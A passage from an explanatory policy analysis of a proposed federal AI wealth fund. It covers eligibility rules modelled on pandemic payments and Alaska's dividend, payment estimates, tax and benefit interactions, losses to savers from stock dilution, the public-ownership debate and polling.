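- On what date, or for how long, would a person have to meet the conditions?

If Congress left an eligibility question open, a court might decide it or an older law might apply. The 2020 law behind the first pandemic payment did not mention prisoners. The Internal Revenue Service decided that they were ineligible and asked those it had paid to return the money. In *Scholl v. Mnuchin*, a federal court in California ordered the agency to stop using imprisonment as a reason to withhold payments.

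Immigration status could cause a similar dispute. A 1996 welfare law bars many noncitizens, including people in the country illegally and most temporary visitors, from any "federal public benefit". Lawyers could argue over whether an equal payment to everyone counts as one. If Congress wanted to pay all residents, writing an exception to that law would be safer.

### The federal payments of 2020 and 2021

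During the Covid pandemic, the government sent most Americans three payments, of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult. US citizens and "resident aliens" could qualify for the third payment, according to the IRS's *Updated details about the third round of Economic Impact Payments*. "Resident alien" is a tax category that includes permanent residents and many people on work visas. Recipients also generally needed a Social Security number, which ruled out most immigrants without legal status.

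The Social Security number requirement caused trouble for families in which only some members had a number. Under the first payment's rules, a couple filing jointly got nothing if either spouse lacked a number, unless one of them served in the military, according to the IRS's *Coronavirus Aid, Relief and Economic Security Act (CARES Act) statistics*. Congress later relaxed this rule, and a spouse with a number could get $1,400 even if the other had none, according to the IRS's *Here’s how the third Economic Impact Payment is different from earlier payments*. Parents without numbers could get $1,400 for a child who had one.

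The first two rounds added money only for children under 17, according to a comparison by the Congressional Research Service. Families got nothing extra for 17-year-olds, college students or disabled adults they claimed as dependents, and those dependents could not get their own payments either. The third round covered dependents of any age.

All three rounds had income limits. Single people got the full amount with an adjusted gross income (income after certain deductions) of up to $75,000. The limit was $112,500 for heads of household, who are mostly single parents, and $150,000 for married couples filing together. The first payment shrank by 5% of income above those limits, while the third fell to zero over a narrow income range. A single person without children who earned $78,000 would have received $1,050 of the first payment's $1,200 and $560 of the third payment's $1,400.

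The law for the first round of payments did not exclude people who had died, and by the end of April 2020 the government had sent nearly 1.1 million payments to dead people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second round excluded anyone who died before January 1, 2020, and the third excluded anyone who died before January 1, 2021.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has no income limit but requires a longer connection to the state. Applicants must have lived there for the whole previous calendar year and must intend to stay indefinitely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements*. The division's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2025 as the qualifying year for the 2026 dividend, so someone who moved to Alaska on January 2, 2025, would first qualify for the 2027 dividend.

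A national version of this rule would delay payments to new immigrants and to Americans returning from abroad, but it would not affect people who move between states.

Alaskans must also apply, and must have spent at least 72 consecutive hours in the state during the previous two years, according to Justia's *2024 Alaska Statutes* (2024). Noncitizens qualify if they are permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, according to Pocket Law's *Eligibility*. A foreign engineer on a temporary work visa could not get Alaska's dividend, but could have received the federal pandemic payments, which had broader rules for noncitizens.

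Children get the same amount as adults. A parent or guardian applies for them, and a child's eligibility generally follows that adult's, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Military Eligibility*. But the child must also meet the residence rule. In a dispute over six siblings' 2025 dividends, the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of O, B, F, J, and N.T & L.T* held that their father's eligibility could not substitute for their own. Each child had to have lived in Alaska for all of 2024.

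Alaska denies its dividend to people sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year, people in prison for a felony, and some repeat offenders jailed for misdemeanors. A rule like this needs a way to correct mistakes, which Alaska added in June 2026 with a law that lets wrongfully convicted people claim the dividends they missed, according to *Wrongfully convicted Alaskans can now apply for withheld PFDs under new law* (Smith, 2026).

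Newsday reported that more than 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents were due to receive the 2025 dividend. If a federal payment reached the same share of the population, a little over 80%, about 277 million people would get $1,263 each. A national program would probably reach a larger share, because some of the Alaskans who don't receive the dividend recently moved from other states.

### OpenAI's "every citizen"

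OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund has few rules to compare with the bill's. The company describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give "every citizen" a stake, and the proposal suggests that the fund's returns could go directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the full passage on the fund in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

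Taken literally, "every citizen" includes children, prisoners, billionaires and Americans abroad. It excludes permanent residents, and also most people born in American Samoa, who are US nationals but not citizens.

Altman, in *American Equity*, once suggested a narrower group, proposing that "every adult US citizen" get a yearly share of the country's economic output.

Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's phrase "every citizen" in its findings, but this would not limit payments to citizens, because findings give Congress's reasons for acting and do not set rules.

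| Question | Federal payments, 2020–21 | Alaska's dividend | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Money went to the adult who claimed them; under 17 only in the first two rounds | Same amount as adults; a parent or guardian applies | Part of "every citizen" |
| Noncitizens | Resident aliens with Social Security numbers | Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum | Not eligible |
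| Americans abroad | Eligible | Not eligible, apart from residents on permitted absences | Part of "every citizen" |
| Territories | Eligible; territorial governments sent the money | Does not apply | Citizens only |
| Prisoners | Eligible | Many not eligible | No exclusion |
| Income limit for the full amount | $75,000 single, $112,500 head of household, $150,000 couple | None | None |
| Timing | Recent tax return; cutoff dates for deaths in the last two rounds | Whole previous calendar year | No rule |

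### How eligibility changes the payment

The pandemic laws fixed the amount for each person, so the total cost rose with the number of recipients. Sanders's fund would instead divide the same $350 billion draw among however many people qualified.

| Who is paid | Approximate number | Yearly payment each |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 341.8 million | $1,024 |
| Citizens only | 318 million | $1,101 |
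| Adults only | 270 million | $1,296 |
| Adult citizens only | 248 million | $1,411 |
| Adults under an income limit | 216 million | $1,620 |

These figures cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia and are calculated as if Congress spent the whole draw on payments. All except the total population are rounded estimates, based on roughly 24 million noncitizens and 72 million children.

The last row is the least certain because it assumes that an income limit would exclude 20% of adults. The White House expected about 85% of households to receive the third pandemic payment. Incomes have risen since then, so the same dollar limits would exclude more people now. If the limit excluded 15% of adults, the payment would be $1,525, and if it excluded 30%, it would be $1,852.

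Congress could ask for a better estimate before choosing a limit, as it did in March 2021. *State-Level Estimates of Eligibility for a Proposed Third Direct Payment* (Boyle and Carter 2021), which the Congressional Research Service prepared for Senator Chuck Schumer, estimated how many households in each state would qualify. For the AI fund, Congress would need a count of people rather than households, because the number of people would determine the size of each payment.

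Excluding noncitizens would probably be the most contentious choice, yet it would add only $77 to everyone else's payment. Excluding children would add $272 to each adult's payment, but most families with children would receive less in total. A household with one child would receive more only if it had at least four adults.

Some other eligibility choices would barely change the payment. Excluding the roughly 1.25 million people in state and federal prisons would add less than $4 to each payment. Including Americans abroad would change it slightly more, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. Adding 4 million to the resident population would lower the payment to $1,012, and adding 9 million would lower it to $998, just below the advertised amount.

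A fixed draw also makes late claims harder to pay. Suppose the government found 330 million eligible people and divided the $350 billion among them, at $1,061 each. If the other 11.8 million residents then came forward, paying them the same amount would cost another $12.5 billion. Alaska reduces this problem by setting an application deadline before it announces the dividend. Congress could do the same, or hold back part of the draw for late claims.

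### Getting the money to people

The bill does not name an agency to make the payments. The Treasury is the obvious candidate, because it would house the fund and already includes the IRS, which delivered the pandemic payments.

The IRS delivered the pandemic stimulus payments through a refundable tax credit, which pays people even if they owe no tax. For the third round, the agency sent the money in advance, based on 2020 or 2019 tax returns, according to the Congressional Research Service. Households that received too little could claim the rest on their next return.

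People who file no tax return are harder to reach. The IRS automatically sent pandemic stimulus payments to many of them because they received Social Security, Supplemental Security Income (a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled), veterans' benefits or railroad retirement benefits, according to Sen. Reed's office. That still left non-filers who received none of those benefits. In September 2020, the IRS wrote to about 9 million people who might have missed the first stimulus payment. At $1,024 each, 9 million people would be owed about $9.2 billion a year from Sanders's fund.

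The Social Security Administration could make the payments instead. It issues the numbers that would identify most recipients and already pays more than 70 million people a month, but it does not have current bank details for most working-age adults. An application system like Alaska's could reach people missing from both agencies' records, but it would miss anyone who didn't apply, and the government would have to check hundreds of millions of claims.

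The IRS sent the third payment by direct deposit, paper check or prepaid debit card. The Treasury began phasing out paper checks in September 2025, so people without bank accounts would probably rely more on cards.

Congress would also have to decide whether the government could keep a payment to cover a person's debts. The bill has no protection like the one for the third pandemic payment, which the IRS could not use to collect back taxes or other overdue federal debts.

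### Taxes and other benefits

The bill has no rule on whether recipients would owe tax on the payments, so the payments would probably count as ordinary income, as Alaska's dividend does under federal law. A worker in the 12% tax bracket would then owe $123 on a $1,024 payment, and one in the 22% bracket would owe $225. A child with no other income would usually owe nothing.

The poorest recipients could lose far more through cuts to their benefits. SSI excludes the first $20 of most income each month, then reduces the benefit by a dollar for each further dollar of unearned income. The maximum federal benefit for one person in 2026 is $994 a month. If someone receiving that amount and no other income got $1,024 in one month, the countable $1,004 would reduce the SSI payment to zero, leaving the person $30 better off. Twelve monthly installments of about $85 would leave the same person $240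 better off over the year.

In most states, SSI recipients automatically get Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, so losing SSI could disrupt their coverage. Most other people on Medicaid qualify under an income limit that counts mainly taxable income. A taxable payment could push some of them over that limit, but a tax-free one generally would not.

Food aid usually falls by at least 30 cents for each extra dollar of countable income. If the program counted monthly installments of $85 as income, a typical recipient household would lose about $26 a month in food aid for each person paid. The program might instead classify a single yearly payment as savings.

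Alaska runs a "hold harmless" program that replaces some of the federal benefits people lose because of its dividend. Congress could avoid the need for such a program by excluding the AI fund's payments from income in the eligibility rules.

A refundable tax credit would provide much of that protection automatically. The Congressional Research Service explained in its description of a proposed 2020 payment that such a credit would be tax-free and would not count as income or savings for 12 months in federally funded benefit programs. But the government normally pays refundable credits from general revenue, so the law would have to charge the cost to the AI fund.

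The 12-month limit would matter more for a yearly payment than for a one-time check. A single person on SSI generally cannot have more than $2,000 in savings. Someone who saved every $1,024 payment would exceed that limit once two payments were more than a year old.

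## What the payment would be worth to a household

If Congress divided the full $350 billion draw equally, a family of four would get $4,096 a year. For a family with no shares, nearly all of that would be a net gain. A family with retirement savings would get the same payment, but the stock tax would already have reduced its savings by halving existing shareholders' stake in each AI company.

### What an index fund would lose

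Many Americans own stock in AI companies through index funds, which hold shares of every company on a list such as the S&P 500. A 401(k), the usual retirement account at American employers, often includes one. When Nvidia issued its new shares to the Treasury, the fund would hold as many shares as before, but the worker's balance would fall.

Axios asked whether diluting the shares held by 401(k) managers and public pension funds would take from the average Americans Sanders wants to help. The bill does not exempt these savers, and an exemption would be hard to write because a teacher's retirement fund and a billionaire own identical shares in the same company. Congress would have to compensate savers separately, perhaps through a tax credit.

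The loss depends on how much of the index fund is in AI businesses. The "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia and Microsoft, make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, according to Prospect. The tax would not cover most of Apple or the non-AI parts of Microsoft and Amazon, but it would cover chipmakers outside the seven. The examples assume that AI businesses make up 25% of an index fund.

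The Treasury would take half of that quarter, or 12.5% of the fund's value. A family of four with $500,000 in the fund would lose $62,500, more than 15 years of payments.

| Family's index fund | One-time loss | Years of $4,096 payments needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| $50,000 | $6,250 | 1.5 |
| $100,000 | $12,500 | 3.1 |
| $328,000 | $41,000 | 10 |
| $500,000 | $62,500 | 15.3 |
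| $1 million | $125,000 | 30.5 |

Over ten years, a family of four would come out behind if it held more than about $328,000, and a person living alone would if they held more than about $82,000. The family's threshold would rise to $546,000 if AI businesses made up 15% of the fund and fall to $234,000 if they made up 35%.

Counting only ten years of payments could understate the bill's benefit to the family, since the payments could continue indefinitely, but it also ignores the return the lost shares would have earned. The family's loss can also be compared with its equal share of the fund, which is worth $81,920 for four people. On that basis, the family would be worse off only if its index fund held more than about $655,000. But the family could not sell its share of the federal fund to pay for a house or a nursing home, as it could with its own savings. That would matter much more to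 a couple about to retire than to a couple in their twenties, who have saved less and would collect payments for longer.

Savers would also lose the stock even if Congress never paid them. If the fund had to rely on shareholder dividends at their current level, it could pay about $102 a person. A family of four with as little as $33,000 in an index fund would then lose more than it received over ten years.

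Traditional pensions work differently because the employer promises a fixed monthly amount. Suppose a state pension fund has $40 billion in US stocks, a quarter of it in AI businesses. The tax would cost it $5 billion. Retirees would usually get the same checks, and the state would have to fill the gap with higher contributions from taxpayers or current workers.

### Who owns the stock

Most of the loss would fall on wealthy people. The richest 0.1% of households held $13.3 trillion in stocks and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. That is an average of almost $100 million for each of roughly 135,000 households. If the same 25% of that were in AI businesses, the average loss would be about $12 million per household.

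The richest 1% of households held $28.3 trillion of stock in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*. This was about half of the stock households owned outside workplace retirement plans. The poorer half of households owned about 1% of that stock.

Foreign investors own close to a fifth of US stock. If they own 18% of the AI companies, they would lose about $1.3 trillion of the $7 trillion and receive none of the payments. Americans as a group would gain that amount, about $3,700 a person.

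That leaves $5.7 trillion for American owners to lose. If the poorer half of households bore 1% of it, they would lose $57 billion. They would receive half of the yearly payments, or $175 billion, so they would recover their loss in about four months. Their workplace retirement accounts would add to the loss, but probably not by enough to change the result.

Axios's case is stronger for the middle class. Workplace retirement accounts such as 401(k)s are spread much more widely than other stock. The top 0.1% of households own 1.2% of the money in them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, and the rest of the top 1% own another 10.6%. The other 99% of households own the remaining 88%, and they include many people who would not think of themselves as investors.

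Most of the fund would have to come from shareholders other than the billionaires Sanders names. The eight richest Americans are together worth more than $2.9 trillion, according to his office's bill summary. Even if all of that wealth were in AI stock, the tax would take about $1.45 trillion from them, roughly a fifth of the fund.

### Whether the public could lose

Sanders's claim that the public cannot lose money is mostly true of the Treasury, which would pay nothing for the shares and so would have no purchase price to write off if they became worthless. Gizmodo repeated the argument, writing that "even if the stock tanks, it's not like we paid for it."

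The Treasury would still lose some tax revenue, because private owners would have smaller capital gains to tax. If $2 trillion of the transferred value would otherwise have been taxable at 20%, the Treasury would eventually collect $400 billion less, which is more than a full year's draw.

The claim is false for people who already own AI stock, because they are part of the public and they paid for it. They would lose money when the Treasury received its shares, or earlier if investors saw the tax coming, even without a crash.

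A crash would then reduce both the value of their remaining shares and their yearly payment. Stocks already made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

A family with no shares could hardly lose from the transfer itself. If AI stocks halved, its payment would fall to about $2,048, still more than it gets now. The family could lose indirectly, for example if its state raised taxes to cover a pension fund's losses or if Congress cut another benefit because of the new payment.

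### The argument over public ownership

Baker, who opposes the fund from the left, argues that progressives should not want to give a president more power over business, because President Trump has used federal power to enrich his family and silence critics. He adds that voters elected Trump twice and could choose someone similar again.

The People's Policy Project replied in an article that the socialist magazine Jacobin also ran under the title *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up*. Baker's example of Trump silencing critics involved CBS, a private company in which the government has no stake. Trump also shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of Anthropic. The think tank found that he had done little with the businesses the government does own. His most important intervention at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was to stop it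 from outsourcing some computer jobs.

These examples show that a president can bully companies without owning them. They are weaker evidence that ownership would add little power, because half the votes at nearly every large AI company would give a president much more power than the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Postal Service do.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely instead on the bipartisan Commission, which they compare to the Federal Reserve. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a right-leaning research center at Stanford University, describes a stronger safeguard in Canada's national pension fund, where a professional board chooses its own managers. Changing the law behind that fund takes broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Under Sanders's bill, congressional leaders would draw up the lists of nominees, and a later Congress could rewrite the Commission's goals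 by ordinary legislation.

Baker also thinks AI is probably a bubble. He notes that Nvidia was worth roughly 20% of US gross domestic product at its peak, while Microsoft never reached 6% in the 1990s boom. He concludes that the fund would end up channeling money to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. That would be a good objection if the fund bought its shares, but Sanders would take them for free. The bill also bars the fund from using its money to rescue failing AI companies. But a government that owned half of a failing company, and had promised voters a yearly check, might be more tempted to rescue it with other money, which the ban doesn't cover.

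Reason argues that Sanders undermines his plan's own source of money by letting the fund's directors put public goals ahead of profit. The Commission would indeed have no duty to protect the payment. "Financial solvency" is one of its goals, but a company can stay solvent for decades without earning much for its owners.

The People's Policy Project replies that critics contradict themselves by treating the state as a greedy investor in one argument and a careless planner in the next. A public owner's behavior depends on the officials in charge. That is a fair reply to the claim that the fund must fail, but it gives recipients no assurance about the size of their checks.

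Putting safety first would also cost a household more if it owned more stock. If a decision lowered the value of every AI company by 1%, a family of four with no shares would lose $41 a year in payments. A family of four that had $500,000 in an index fund before the tax would lose the same $41 a year, plus $625 of its remaining savings. People with little stock would therefore lose less money by supporting a cautious Commission.

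A public stake could also make the government less willing to regulate, a danger that both Prospect and Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raise. Prospect cites Norway, which has made progress on environmental policy but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shareholders would bear most of the tax and are the people best able to pay it. Equal payments strengthen their case, because a person with no stock would get as much as a billionaire. The Federal Reserve figures support them on who would gain and lose overall, though not for every retiree with a large 401(k). Bearer-Friend and Polcz go too far when they write that the fund "would be obligated to make public distributions", because Congress could decline to release any money.

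The defenders also disagree about the size of the fund. The People's Policy Project counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a separate company for Google's Gemini models, and values the government's stake at over $1 trillion. A $1 trillion fund would pay a family of four about $585 a year. Savers would also lose much less with a fund of this size, particularly because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet in stock indexes when the article appeared.

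Reason (2026) also argued that ordinary savers already share in the AI boom, citing an 11% rise in a year in the average 401(k) balance at Fidelity, a large investment company. But few people seem to feel they have benefited. In a June poll by the research firm Verasight, 12% of adults said AI companies had improved their finances, 25% said the companies had made them worse and 63% saw no effect.

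### If AI displaced many workers

A payment of $1,024 would equal about six days' pay on a $60,000 salary. It would help a poor household with rent or a car repair, but it would not support someone who had lost a job.

US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If wages have since grown by 4.5% a year, the total for 2026 is about $13 trillion. The $350 billion draw equals 2.7% of that. If AI eliminated a tenth of all wages, the draw would equal about 27% of the loss, but most of the money would go to people who had kept their jobs or never had one.

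Payments would be much larger if they went only to displaced workers instead of everyone. Sanders told NPR that AI might eliminate tens of millions of jobs over the next decade. The draw would provide $17,500 each for 20 million people, or $70,000 each for 5 million. Congress could design the payments this way, but it would have to decide who had lost work because of AI.

The fund might grow if AI companies profited by replacing workers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that investors already expect a large transfer of wealth from labor to capital. But to replace a tenth of wages with a 5% draw, the fund would need about $26 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $52 trillion, almost four times the $14 trillion used in Sanders's estimate.

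Baker doubts that AI will cause job losses on that scale. If AI were replacing many workers, output per hour should be rising quickly, but he notes that productivity growth was very weak in the two quarters before he wrote. He grants that quarterly figures are erratic and that the future could be different.

If mass displacement did come, Baker would respond with older policies. He would start overtime pay after 32 hours a week instead of 40, raise the overtime premium from 50% to 100%, enforce antitrust law, and let cheap Chinese AI compete. Unlike a $1,000 check, a shorter week would spread the remaining work among more people.

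Sanders seems to accept that the check is too small for this purpose, since he told NPR that public control of the companies mattered more. That priority makes sense if the Commission could prevent layoffs, but its directors would sit on the boards of companies that make AI. It would have no directors at most of the banks, insurers and retailers that might use AI to replace staff. The directors could delay a product or restrict its sale, which might slow job losses but could also reduce the fund's value.

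### Other proposals

Vice President JD Vance favors what he calls "pre-distribution". He argues that sending cash to poor people makes them subservient to the rich and has never produced a stable society, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. He would rather give workers "a seat at the bargaining table", which he compares to collective bargaining. His idea doesn't include a wage rule, an ownership share or a list of who would get a seat, so its value to a family can't be calculated.

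Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028, invested in a fund of US stocks. At a 7% return, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. Under Sanders's plan, a child could receive about $18,400 over the same period if Congress paid the full amount every year. But Trump Accounts already exist, and the child owns the money. Sanders's stock tax would take about $125 from each $1,000 in the accounts.

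OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund is closer to Sanders's plan, and the company wants it to include people who own no investments. The proposal doesn't set the fund's size, so the payment could be almost any amount. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each hand over 5% of their stock, according to Prospect. At the company values used earlier, that stock would be worth about $373 billion, and a 5% annual draw would pay each person about $55 a year. Prospect says Altman would probably consider giving up the stock a bargain if it protected OpenAI from regulation.

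Trump has wanted a federal wealth fund since February 2025, but his administration had made little progress by late July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Federal agencies had instead made 30 investments in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel, worth $27 billion in total. Paying out 5% of that amount each year would give each American about $4 a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that voluntary deals with AI companies would probably give the public no voting rights, and that this administration or the next could cancel them.

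Sanders's own bill had still not left the Senate Finance Committee in early December.

### What the polls measured

The most widely reported poll on the plan is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On June 18 and 19, it asked 1,690 adults whether they supported legislation requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half read that "a Senator" had proposed the legislation, and the other half read that Sanders had.

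| Version of the question | People asked | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 849 | 21% | 48% | 69% |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | 841 | 24% | 40% | 64% |

The five-point difference could be due to chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample, which implies about 4 points for each half and more than 5 for the difference between them. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

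The poll offered no "not sure" option on this question, and most supporters were only "somewhat" supportive. An earlier poll suggests how much the missing option could matter. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) described a sovereign wealth fund as a government-owned investment fund and asked whether the United States should create one. 36% were in favor, 37% opposed and 27% not sure. Only 10% could correctly explain what a sovereign wealth fund was before hearing the description. The question did not mention AI, so the two results are not directly comparable.

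*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this support to layoffs and describes the idea as fringe before the layoffs began. That may be right, but a single poll can't show that opinion changed.

When the question did not name Sanders, support was highest among people under 30, at 81%, compared with 62% among those 65 and over. Older people tend to own more stock, so their lower support fits their financial interests, but Verasight did not ask about investments. It also did not mention the $1,000 payment or the possible loss to retirement accounts, so the result does not show how many people would accept that loss in exchange for the payment.
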